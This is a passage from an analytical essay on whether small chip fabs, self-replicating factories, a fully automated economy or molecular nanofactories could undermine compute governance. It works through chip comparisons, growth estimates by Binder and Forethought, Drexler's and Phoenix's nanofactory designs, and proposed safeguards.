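| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 18 | 5.4 kW | $3,800 | 16 TB/s |
| Google's first TPU (2015) | 28 nm | 49 | 3.7 kW | $2,600 | 1.7 TB/s |
| Nvidia K40 (2013) | 28 nm | 520 | 120 kW | $86,000 | 150 TB/s |
| Imaginary AI chip | 300 nm | About 40,000 | About 500 kW | About $370,000 | Unknown |

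The comparison is rough because the chips calculate with different precision. The V100 row uses 16-bit numbers, and the TPU row uses 8-bit integers, which are adequate for running many models but usually too coarse for training. The K40 row compares its 32-bit calculations with the B200's 16-bit ones, which exaggerates the K40's disadvantage. Even so, the two 28 nm chips show how much design matters. Google's TPU, built specifically for AI, needs only about four times as much power as a B200 for the same 8-bit arithmetic.

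The last row scales the TPU up to 300 nm. Each chip would hold about 1/115 as many transistors per unit of area and would probably run at around a seventh of the speed. The larger transistors, at a higher voltage, would use very roughly 140 times as much energy for each calculation. The result could easily be off by several times, but the electricity alone would still cost far more each year than the purchase price of a B200.

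Matching 10,000 B200s would take about 400 million of these chips and 5 gigawatts of power, more than twice the planned demand of TSMC's Phoenix campus. A small fab finishing one chip a minute would need over 750 years to make them. Chips at 300 nm therefore don't threaten compute governance, no matter how many small fabs can make them.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on V100s, which are 12 nm chips. A government could accept a power bill five times as high as its competitors', and better algorithms reduce the computing a given model needs. A distributed fab would therefore start to matter at around 28 nm to 12 nm. But a V100 has 21 billion transistors, more than 17 million times as many as Zeloof's largest chip, and nearly all of them have to work.

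Memory is a further obstacle. An AI chip has to fetch a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fast enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. The 49 TPUs have about a fifth of the B200's memory bandwidth, so they would often be idle, waiting for data. The V100 avoids this problem with high-bandwidth memory, which a small fab can't make. A designer can put memory on the processor, as the American company Groq did with a 14 nm chip, but each Groq chip holds only 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would need more than 300 of them just to store it.

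### What a small fab still has to buy

Zeloof kept his process simple partly by choosing wafers that came from the supplier with a suitable oxide layer, Hackaday reports. He also found a way to make his gates without silane, a gas that catches fire on contact with air. A fab making AI chips could not avoid as many difficult materials, even if it built all its own machines, as Fab2 plans to.

| Input | Why a small fab would buy it | How useful it is for control |
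|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Purifying silicon and growing crystals require separate plants | Limited, because all chipmakers use them |
| Process gases | They must be very pure, and many are dangerous to make | Limited, because small fabs need small amounts |
| Resists | Manufacturers keep their best recipes secret | Better for EUV resists than for electron-beam resists, which laboratories can easily buy |
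| High-bandwidth memory | It requires another advanced fab | Good, because there are three main makers |
| Advanced packaging | It has to join the processor and memory through thousands of tiny connections | Moderate, because few companies do it in volume |

Memory is the most useful of these inputs for an overseer to track because it goes mainly into AI chips. Wafers and gases go to thousands of legitimate customers, so a secret fab's purchases would be difficult to distinguish from a university's.

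If Fab2 succeeded, the company could become a chokepoint. Its customers would depend on it for machines and probably for repairs, and the American government could require it to record each fab it sold. Controlling fabs through the company would not work if the fabs could make more fabs, or if others could build them from published designs, as the Hacker Fab's students want people to do with their tools.

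A room-sized fab would be hard to find, but the computers built from its chips might be easier to detect. With chips like the V100, a data centre equivalent to 10,000 B200s would need 54 megawatts for its processors instead of 10, and would have to remove the heat they produce.

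## Factories that build copies of themselves

If a factory with one electron-beam writer, making 110 AI chips a year, could build a copy of itself, and each copy could do the same, ten rounds of copying would result in about a thousand writers making more than 110,000 chips a year. Self-replication would therefore undermine the argument that small fabs make too few chips to threaten compute governance, which is true of a single writer. But each factory would have to make every part of the next one, including the chips that control it, and designers of self-replicating factories have usually planned to get those chips from elsewhere.

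### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design included a constructor, which builds whatever machine a coded description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description. If the description specifies the constructor and copier, the constructor builds a second pair and the copier gives it a copy of the description, so the new machine can do the same. Von Neumann imagined the machine taking its components from a store of ready-made parts. He was interested in the logic of reproduction, so he did not need to explain where the parts came from.

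A 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, proposed a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. Rockets would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, made up of robots, solar power, and equipment for extracting materials from lunar soil and making them into parts. The seed would produce its own mass in new equipment in about a year. If every copy did the same, the factory would reach about 100,000 tonnes after ten years.

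The study team thought the seed could make 90–96% of its own parts by mass, a measure they called closure. They called the rest "vitamin parts", after the substances a body needs in small amounts but can't make. These included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Such parts are light enough to ship from Earth, while the equipment for making them is heavy and complicated.

The study also pointed out that a factory must be able to make each part fast enough and in large enough numbers. A seed with one electron-beam writer might be able to make every chip it needs and still take decades to finish a set.

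Freitas and Merkle (2004) survey the field in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and list 137 properties in which designs can differ. Some of the machines they cover only join a few finished modules, while others would start from raw materials. A claim that a machine replicates itself therefore means little until we know what it starts with. Robots that assemble more robots from purchased circuit boards, for example, do not weaken control of chip fabrication.

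### Why chips are usually the missing part

RepRap is probably the best-known real machine of this kind. It is an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath began developing in 2005. It prints plastic parts, and early models could print roughly half of the parts for another RepRap, not counting nuts and bolts. Owners bought the motors, metal rods and electronics and assembled the printer by hand.

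RepRap spread even though its builders had to buy some parts, because shops all over the world sell the cheap motors and simple controller chips it needs. Unlike advanced AI chips, these parts are not a chokepoint.

A chip weighs a few grams, but the equipment that makes it can outweigh the rest of the factory. One EUV machine weighs 180 tons, more than NASA's entire seed, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States. Raising closure from 96% to 100% might require making the factory many times larger, and it would then need more chips to run.

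Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has proposed avoiding microchips. His lunar machines would use vacuum tubes, which can switch current like transistors but are made mainly of metal, glass and ceramics that a lunar factory could produce. He suggests wiring the tubes into simple neural networks, partly to keep their number manageable.

Vacuum tubes might be enough to control a robot arm, but they would be impractical for training AI models. Replacing the 21 billion transistors in a single V100 with tubes would take 21 gigawatts even if each tube used only one watt, and the tubes would switch far more slowly. Ellery's factory could therefore reach full closure without weakening compute governance, because it would not make any chips powerful enough to need tracking.

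### How imported chips limit growth

Suppose that chips make up 4% of a factory's mass and that the factory has to import all of them. Each tonne of new factory then needs 0.04 tonnes of chips. If suppliers deliver M tonnes of chips a year, the factory can add at most

M ÷ 0.04 = 25M tonnes a year

The factory can't exceed this limit however large it already is, so it grows by the same amount every year (linearly) instead of by the same percentage (exponentially). The next table shows how a 100-tonne factory that could otherwise double every year grows with unlimited chips and with imports of 4 tonnes of chips a year.

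| Year | Unlimited chips | 4 tonnes of chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 1 | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| 2 | 400 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| 5 | 3,200 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
| 10 | 102,400 tonnes | 1,100 tonnes |

The table does not account for wear. If chips lasted ten years, the limited factory would stop growing at 1,000 tonnes, because replacements would then use up all 4 tonnes delivered each year. If the supplier stopped deliveries, the factory would gradually shrink.

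Whoever supplies the chips therefore controls how fast the factory grows, even though the factory makes 96% of itself. The owner could weaken this control by stockpiling chips before the supplier imposed conditions, or by redesigning the factory to use fewer of them. If the imported share fell from 4% to 0.1%, the same 4 tonnes of imports would allow 4,000 tonnes of growth a year instead of 100. Small shipments are also easy to smuggle, since 4 tonnes would fit in one lorry.

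### How fast a fully automated economy could double

A whole industrial economy has much higher closure than NASA's seed, because it already makes steel, machine tools and chips. It still needs human workers, but if robots and AI could replace them all, it could in principle grow by copying itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how this might happen in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Eventually, very small machines might take over production.

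In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would initially double in about a year, whereas the last doubling took six. One of its methods compares the annual output of American factories with the value of their buildings and machines. That value is about twice the output, so physical capital could replace itself in around two years, and Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this. Growth would accelerate as robots became cheaper to make, and Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days. Its evidence for this limit is that rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. These examples show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but not that a system able to make computer chips could do so.

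Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He assumed that robots and computers do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes.

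The calculation is simplest for an economy with one industry. Suppose it has $100 of machines and makes $120 of goods a year. It uses $45 of the goods as materials and $15 to replace worn-out machines, which leaves $60 to add to its stock of machines. The economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months. With 398 industries, Binder has to find the mix in which they all grow at the same rate and each can buy what it needs from the others.

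Compared with today's economy, that mix raises construction from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%. The next table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds an obstacle to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories staffed day and night, with normal downtime | Factories that never stop |
|---|---|---|
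| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and installation delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output going to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

These figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries and uses no new technology except what is needed to replace workers. In the second part of his series, Binder estimates that energy production would take roughly four years to double the first time, because today's economy makes too little machinery and metal to grow at full speed.

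In Part 3, Binder lets the economy reorganise production using only current or past methods, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. An automated economy would not need offices, for example, and it could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It could also return to older ways of making steel or aluminium, which used more labour but less equipment. Binder calls these changes a grab bag and is unsure about several of them.

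A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, objected that the series shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems right, since Binder says his estimates follow only if AI can do all the work, and he does not try to show that it will.

### Would chips hold the economy back?

Binder's figures are probably least reliable for advanced chips. His tables describe the American economy of 2017, two years before the first commercial chips made with EUV. He also treats that economy as closed, although the United States imports its EUV machines and most of its advanced chips. The tables record a lithography machine only as money spent on machinery, so the calculation doesn't reflect ASML's monopoly.

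A commenter on Part 1 similarly assumed that doubling the output of advanced chips would plausibly be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and thought that doubling chip output every year with current technology could be difficult. The commenter still expected fast growth overall.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chipmaking accounts for too little of the economy's capital to hold the economy back, even if it costs much more than he assumed. If fabs take a long time to build, he argued, the economy can build more of them. He was sceptical of a chip bottleneck, but admitted that he had not examined the sector in detail and might have missed one hidden inside a larger industry. The commenter answered that the outcome depends on whether extra money can speed up a very complex industry with long lead times, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth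 doubling rather than the first.

Binder is right that a small industry is easier to expand ahead of demand. If fabs take two years to build and the economy doubles every year, builders have to start work now on the fabs for an economy four times as large. The economy could afford this if fabs were only a small part of its capital. But the fabs would need lithography machines, whose makers would need more mirrors and precise stages, and each of these suppliers would have to expand early too. A low share of total cost doesn't show that they can, since chips were only 4% of the factory in the lunar example and still limited how fast the rest could grow.

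The Samsung engineer's essay is much more pessimistic. It predicts that if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow by about 17–18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because fabs already automate almost everything except maintenance. Lithography machines would remain scarce, because assembling one and setting it up in a fab takes seven to nine months, and ASML's suppliers also need time to expand.

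The engineer calls this forecast a guess, and it covers a shorter period than Binder's estimates, which apply once the whole economy has changed to suit fast growth. Binder's estimate of four years for the first doubling of energy is close to what the engineer implies for chips. They disagree mainly about what happens later, when robots could be building factories for ASML's suppliers as well as new fabs. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML reach more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. An overseer could check this from sales records.

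Another commenter suggested that EUV might be hard to expand quickly, but that production of older kinds of chip might not be. An automated economy could then run on older AI chips that used more power. Binder's pessimistic case gives some idea of how much worse chips would slow growth. When he assumes robots ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing per worker, the economy's doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Making the older chips would still require DUV machines, however, so the chokepoint would move from EUV to an older technology with more suppliers.

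Binder later became more cautious. In Part 4, he estimates that a solar power system designed for fast growth could double in ten days to a month, but he says chips and robots need longer supply chains and might be harder to multiply than energy.

### Chips for millions of robots

The robots' bodies may be easier to multiply than the fabs. According to Binder's summary, the research organisation Epoch AI studied the supply of humanoid robot parts in 2025 and found that factories could plausibly make 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose sharply. It also found that production of more mature kinds of robot had doubled every 10–16 months. In Binder's own model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years, which roughly agrees with Epoch AI's estimate.

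The number of AI chips those robots would need depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses an estimate that one petaFLOP per second, or a million billion calculations a second, is enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips provides about 30 times as much, so one chip could run nearly four robots. The next table shows what 15 million new robots a year would require, assuming 40 working chips per wafer.

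| Computing per robot | AI chips a year | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's central estimate | 4 million | 8,300 |
| 10 times as much | 40 million | 83,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4 billion | 8.3 million |

Less than half the capacity of a 20,000-wafer production unit would be enough on the central estimate, and chips would hardly limit the number of robots. If robots needed 1,000 times as much computing, they would use more than eight times the output that Musk eventually wants from Terafab. Binder accepts that this requirement could slow growth, though he expects it to fall quickly as AI becomes more efficient. The estimate for the brain is uncertain by four orders of magnitude, so the answer could easily lie anywhere in this table. AI systems doing research and office work would also need chips.

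### A large automated economy or a compact seed

Forethought doubts that individual robots will be able to copy themselves. It expects many factories to reproduce as a group by making parts for one another. Binder's calculation likewise covers an entire economy, including mines, smelters and power stations. Industry on this scale would be hard to hide from an overseer. It would also grow out of existing industry, so a few governments and large companies would probably own most of it.

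Existing chip companies would have considerable power over such an economy at first. A country with plenty of robots but no advanced fabs would have to buy chips for them, and the suppliers' governments could demand inspections in return. That power would end once the country's own industry could also make lithography machines and memory, just as it would end if China completed its own supply chain. Outsiders could then count the country's chips only with its consent.

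Fast growth would make that counting less reliable. If inspectors could account for 99% of AI chips, then after the stock doubled five times, the missing 1% would equal 32% of the original stock, which might be enough to train a dangerous model. Negotiations would also have to move faster. If the economy doubled every year, a treaty that took four years to agree would apply to sixteen times as many factories as existed when talks began.

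Countries might be reluctant to slow their growth for inspectors. Binder gives the example of two equal economies, one of which reinvests all its output while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. A limit on growth would therefore be hard to maintain unless rivals accepted it at the same time and could check each other's compliance.

A compact seed that included a fab would make chip fabrication much harder to control. Its owner would not need to buy chips, lithography machines or spare parts, so supply-side control would have nothing to restrict. The owner could also put each copy in a different building, and inspectors would have to look for the electricity and raw materials the copies used, or for the data centres that eventually held their chips.

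Nobody has a credible design for such a seed. One engineer, responding to Binder, estimated that a self-copying machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because many industrial processes run faster on smaller machines. But a machine shop makes metal parts, and a chipmaking seed would also have to purify silicon, make resists and gases, build accurate electron-beam writers or other lithography tools, and achieve a good yield without help from an experienced fab. If it had to import even one of these, such as the resist, the supplier could limit its growth, as the chip supplier could in the lunar example.

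## Molecular nanofactories as makers of computers

A factory could copy itself without importing chips if it could make all its parts, including its computers, from the same simple chemicals. Proponents of atomically precise manufacturing hope to do this by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. They call the machine a nanofactory, and the best-known designs would fit on a table. Nobody has built one, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. If one worked as its designers claim, very little of today's control over chipmaking would survive.

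### Guiding molecules into place

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, so they have no easy way to replace just one of, say, a hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a large molecule. *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) describes a molecular machine called an assembler that would hold the large molecule still and press a small reactive one against the right spot, so that a bond forms only there. This guided bond-making is called mechanosynthesis.

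Living cells already build things with molecular machines. Ribosomes, for example, join amino acids into proteins in the order genes specify. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that people who could design proteins could use them to build machines that position reactive molecules exactly. Those machines would build tougher ones out of materials such as diamond.

Small machines can work quickly because their parts travel such short distances. An assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, and Drexler expected it to place around a million atoms a second. Even at that rate, one assembler would need more than a billion years to build a gram of material, so a useful factory would need enormous numbers of them working at once.

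In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined swarms of assemblers floating in a vat. He later said that the book's standard of proof was less conservative than that of his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, according to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2015). *Nanosystems* instead describes a factory with fixed machinery. Belts carry molecules past stations that each perform one reaction, and these stations build blocks about a micrometre wide. Robot arms then join the blocks into larger and larger parts. Freitas and Merkle count ten stages in the design, which would make a one-kilogram product in about an hour. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts.

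### A computer made of sliding rods

*Nanosystems* also describes a computer without electronics. Its switches are rods about a nanometre wide with knobs on them. Where two rods cross, a knob on one either blocks the other or lets it slide past. A rod that slides can stand for 1 and a rod that stays put for 0, and enough of these crossings can be combined to perform any logical operation.

Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the figures for Drexler's standard example:

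| Property | Claimed value |
|---|---|
| Size | A cube 400 nanometres wide |
| Parts | A million logic gates and 10,000 one-bit registers |
| Speed | About a billion operations a second |
| Power | 60 billionths of a watt |

Freitas expects computers that use moving rods to be perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times slower than electronics on the same scale, because atoms are much heavier than electrons. But rods are easier to understand and model, so they give a cautious estimate of what a nanofactory's computers could do.

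Nvidia's B200 performs about two million billion 16-bit calculations a second and uses 1,000 watts. If one operation of the mechanical computer counts as one such calculation, two million of these computers would match a B200. They would use 0.12 watts and fit in a cube 50 micrometres wide, narrower than most human hairs. Two hundred gigabytes of mechanical memory, roughly what a B200 has, would take up slightly more space than the computers. Ten thousand B200s use 10 megawatts, while their mechanical equivalent would use 1.2 kilowatts, less than an electric kettle. These figures leave out cooling and connections.

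The rods need so little power partly because a spring can return most of the energy a rod uses to push against it. But if thermal noise jiggles the rods with about as much energy as the motion that switches them, a rod may slip past a knob that should have blocked it. Larger parts would be less sensitive to this noise, but they would need more power and vibrate at lower frequencies.

### Phoenix's nanofactory, step by step

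Chris Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American policy group, worked out how to build a factory starting from one molecular machine. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) assumes that a fabricator already exists. This is a programmable machine about 200 nanometres wide that can build objects as large and complex as itself from dissolved molecules. Phoenix argues that engineers could already design the rest.

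Each fabricator makes one nanoblock, a cube about as wide as the fabricator. A nanoblock could hold a processor like Intel's 8086 from 1978. A computer and a few thousand fabricators form a production module, which joins their nanoblocks into blocks a few micrometres wide. The module includes spare fabricators because radiation and failed reactions will disable some.

Small robots then join eight blocks into one that is twice as wide, larger robots join eight of those, and so on. After 19 doublings the block is big enough to hold:

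200 nanometres × 2^19 ≈ 10.5 centimetres

That cube would contain about 140 million billion nanoblocks. Since each fabricator makes one per cycle, the factory would need roughly as many fabricators. Phoenix keeps control simple by using almost no sensors and having identical machines repeat the same fixed motions.

The blocks lock together mechanically. Tiny ridges on one face slide between ridges on the other and spread apart, and a thin wedge drops into each gap to hold them in place. Phoenix estimates that the joint would be nearly half as strong as solid diamond with the smallest ridges. Products could be larger than the factory if they left it folded and opened out afterwards.

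Phoenix calculates that a factory a metre wide, a metre deep and half a metre high might weigh 10 kilograms or less. It could make 4 kilograms of product in three hours and, at best, a copy of itself in 15 hours. In *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Treder reports Phoenix's view that such factories might take less time and effort to develop than most people expect.

The blogger selenite0, who checked the design with his own calculations, thinks the basic idea can work, but that the factory would need a lot of supporting equipment and could not copy itself so fast. Phoenix's figure of 15 hours is the manufacturing time for a design that already works. He says nobody can reliably estimate the time from the first fabricator to a full-size factory, because engineers would have to debug and redesign the machine along the way.

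### From one kilogram to a million tonnes

If a nanofactory and all its copies kept copying themselves, thirty doublings would multiply their mass by about a billion:

1 kg × 2^30 ≈ 1.07 billion kg, or about a million tonnes

At one doubling a day this takes a month. The next table shows how much depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 1 kg to a million tonnes |
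|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Drexler's 1992 design | 30 hours |
| 15 hours | Phoenix's best case | 19 days |
| 1 day | Round number | 30 days |
| 6 weeks | Rats, which Forethought uses as a biological comparison | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | Forethought's initial estimate for robots | 30 years |

Energy would probably slow the fastest growth well before the last doubling. Suppose a kilogram of nanofactory takes 100 kilowatt-hours to make, several times what a kilogram of aluminium takes. At one doubling a day, the last doubling would use more than half the electricity the world generates in a day. The factories would also need cooling, feedstock and space. These limits hardly affect the first ten doublings, which produce a tonne.

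The calculation also requires high closure. Freitas warns that a simple assembler might have very few tools and make very few things. If it could not make its own control computer, for example, imports would limit its growth, as they would the lunar factory's. The owner would also need complete, tested designs for every part. The most important assumption, however, is that a working fabricator exists to start the doubling.

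The growth hardly matters for AI, because a single nanofactory could make a gram of mechanical computers without copying itself. On Drexler's figures, that gram would match about five million B200s and use 600 kilowatts. An overseer who relied on counting chips would therefore lose track of the world's computing power long before nanofactories became common.

### Can it be done?

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley made the best-known objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He pointed out that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the site, so an assembler would need a finger to control each of them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also thought the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

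The same issue carried Drexler's account of the technology, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2001). He and his colleagues replied that assemblers would not need a finger for every atom, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. A tool holds one reactive molecule, whose internal bonds keep its other atoms in place. The tool releases the molecule if it bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool.

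Smalley changed his argument when the two men exchanged letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. He accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said they need water and that machines working in water could not make materials such as silicon or steel. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes and control reactions by moving molecules mechanically. Smalley did not believe that mechanical motion alone could make molecules react as intended.

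Smalley was right that no machine could force every reaction a designer might want. His finger argument is weaker, because experimenters have since made and broken chosen bonds with a single sharp tip. But a nanofactory would have to carry out huge numbers of these reactions in sequence without a person checking them, and neither he nor Drexler could show whether that was possible.

According to a study by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a 2006 review by the US National Academies identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as predictions. The reviewers wrote that the eventual speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and they recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature.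 Open Philanthropy notes that the Royal Society's criticism seems to concern the older idea of free-floating assemblers, so it may not apply to factories.

Later critics have raised more specific problems. The physicist Richard Jones argues that atoms on the surface of a tiny piece of diamond may rearrange and change its shape. He also expects heat to make parts shake and bend, and friction to waste more energy than Drexler calculated. The machines in cells work despite the shaking because they are soft and make use of it. Proponents reply that a coating of hydrogen would keep the surfaces stable, as in Phoenix's design, and that short, thick arms would be stiff enough to resist the shaking. Those replies are reasonable, but they too rest on calculations, since nobody has a working arm to measure.

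Philip Moriarty, another physicist, told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would work only with a limited range of materials. He may not disagree much with *Nanosystems*, which also covers only a limited range, and a few good materials could be enough for a computer. In 2008 Moriarty obtained British public funding to test proposed diamond reactions in the laboratory. Such experiments are probably a better way to settle the question than more written debate.

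Around 2015, Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that the technology might arrive within a decade if there were substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three people interviewed thought it was further away. More than ten years later, no nanofactory exists, but the forecast remains untested because the investment was never made.

### What people can do with single atoms

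In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle ends in a single atom, to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. Xenon barely sticks to anything, so this showed that atoms could be positioned but not that they could be chemically bonded. In 1999 researchers at Cornell used a similar needle to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. In 2003 a group in Osaka used mechanical force alone to pull a silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place.

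The method closest to making useful devices is hydrogen lithography, which researchers at the University of Illinois introduced in 1994. The process starts with a silicon surface covered by one layer of hydrogen atoms. Electrons from the needle of a scanning tunneling microscope knock chosen hydrogen atoms off, leaving reactive spots. A gas containing phosphorus then sticks only to those spots. Heating makes the phosphorus atoms part of the silicon, where they change how it conducts electricity.

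Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney used this method to make a transistor from one phosphorus atom in 2012. In December 2025 her company, Silicon Quantum Computing, reported an 11-qubit quantum processor based on phosphorus atoms in silicon, and in early 2026 it reported arrays of 15,000 tiny phosphorus clusters for simulating materials. Robert Wolkow's group at the University of Alberta has made a logic gate out of reactive spots on silicon, and it can correct mistakes by putting hydrogen atoms back.

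These devices are impressive but far from an AI chip. In 2016 a team in Delft stored a kilobyte by moving individual chlorine vacancies, and needed about ten minutes to write 64 bits. In 2024 a team at University College London placed single arsenic atoms in silicon with a success rate of 97%, compared with the roughly 70% achieved earlier with phosphorus. The next table compares these results with a V100 and with Drexler's claims.

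| Measure | Experiments | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in one device | 15,000 clusters of atoms | 21 billion transistors in a V100 |
| Speed of one tip or arm | One bit in about 9 seconds | A million operations a second in *Nanosystems* |
| Error rate | 3 in 100 | 1 in a trillion, according to Drexler |

If each of the V100's transistors depended on one correctly placed atom, an error rate of 3% would spoil about 630 million of them. Repair would help, but it takes more time on a tip that is already very slow. Suppose a tip moves at 10 nanometres a second and clears a line 0.77 nanometres wide. To pattern half the surface of an 8 cm² chip, it would need

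4 × 10^14 nm² ÷ 7.7 nm² per second ≈ 5 × 10^13 seconds, or about 1.6 million years

That is for one layer, and finishing it in a month would take about 20 million tips working at once. Atom-sized transistors would need less area, but at ten seconds each, one tip would still need more than 6,000 years to make 21 billion of them. Hydrogen lithography is therefore no threat to control of chip fabrication unless somebody learns to run huge numbers of tips at once.

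Progress on diamond is slower still. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network started by Freitas and Merkle, aimed in the long term to build a working diamond-based nanofactory, but nobody has reported building even one moving part for it by mechanosynthesis. Protein design, the first step on Drexler's original route, has advanced much further. Researchers now routinely use AI programs to design new proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. But Jones doubts that soft machines made of protein or DNA could ever build the hard ones Drexler has in mind, and the whole route depends on that step.

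### Almost nothing left to restrict

Controlling supplies would do little to restrict nanofactories, because their owners would need to buy very little. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, the feedstock could be bulk chemicals such as methanol and ammonia, which cost tens of cents a kilogram. So many industries use these chemicals that an overseer could not identify nanofactory owners from their purchases. A nanofactory would also be too small to show up in satellite images. And because it could make its own spare parts and copies, its owner would need no specialised supplier after obtaining the first machine.

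Freitas, in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, imagines a household model that costs about $4,400 and makes a kilogram of goods an hour. If it ran half the time for ten years, its purchase price would add only ten cents to the cost of each kilogram. He mentions that owners might extract their own feedstock from waste or even from the air, and that governments might regulate or ban this. A ban would make owners depend on bottled feedstock, which a government could meter. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because a nanofactory could probably build the extraction equipment too.

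Controls on data centres would also fail if the claims about mechanical computers were right. Inspectors can find 10,000 B200s by their power supply and waste heat, but could not find an equivalent machine that used less power than a kettle. If nanofactories produced computers no more efficient than today's, this part of the problem would largely disappear, because inspectors could still look for large users of electricity.

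Drexler concluded in 1986 that inspectors could not verify a worldwide ban on nanotechnology, since they could never be sure that no laboratory was close to a breakthrough. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, he wrote, so a treaty can define what it forbids and inspectors can look for large plants. But he argued that ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each useful, with no natural place to stop.

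### Controls that proponents designed

A designer can create a scarce input if nature does not provide one. *Engines of Creation* suggests making assemblers that need an artificial "vitamin" or that stop after a fixed number of copies. Drexler also proposed limited assemblers, which would make only the products already programmed into them. People could have cheap houses, cars and computers but could not make weapons unless a machine's builders had allowed it.

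Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely. Drexler imagined giving them a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb. The user would direct the assemblers inside from an ordinary computer, and only information could leave. If anyone tried to open the laboratory, a small charge would produce enough heat to destroy everything inside. After a public safety review, limited assemblers could make the designs developed there.

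These safeguards deal mainly with dangerous replicators and do little to control AI computing. Drexler lists computers among the harmless products, so limited assemblers would give everyone as many as they wanted. A user could also build a computer inside the sealed laboratory and take out only its output. The laboratory's workspace is about as wide as a human hair, which by Drexler's figures is roughly enough room for the equivalent of a B200.

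In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Mike Treder, co-founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed a restricted nanofactory for general use. A single trustworthy international body would develop the technology and distribute tamper-resistant factories that made only approved products. Designers would work with ready-made nanoblocks that the body had judged safe, so most new products would need little review.

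An approved nanoblock might contain a processor, which is a problem for controlling AI because the same block could help run a refrigerator or, in sufficient numbers, train a powerful model. The factory would have to limit how many computing blocks went into each product, and the body would have to stop people from connecting many permitted products together. Security would also have to be nearly perfect. If one owner broke the restrictions on one machine, that machine could make unrestricted copies for everyone else, whereas a hacked benchtop DNA synthesizer can't make another synthesizer.

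After a workshop in 1999, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, drew up voluntary guidelines under which replicators must not be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also recommend encrypted instructions, dependence on an artificial fuel or component, and ways of tracing each system to its maker. These are sensible precautions against accidents, and tracing would help an overseer count nanofactories. But a government or company that wanted a secret supply of AI computers could ignore the guidelines.

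### The first builder's monopoly

For a short time, whoever built the first nanofactory could have more control over computing than anyone has now. ASML depends on thousands of suppliers, and its customers still have to turn its machines into working fabs. The first nanofactory's builder would have the machine, the know-how and the products, and would need almost nothing from anyone else. It could design the nanofactories it released to record every computer they made, or it could release none.

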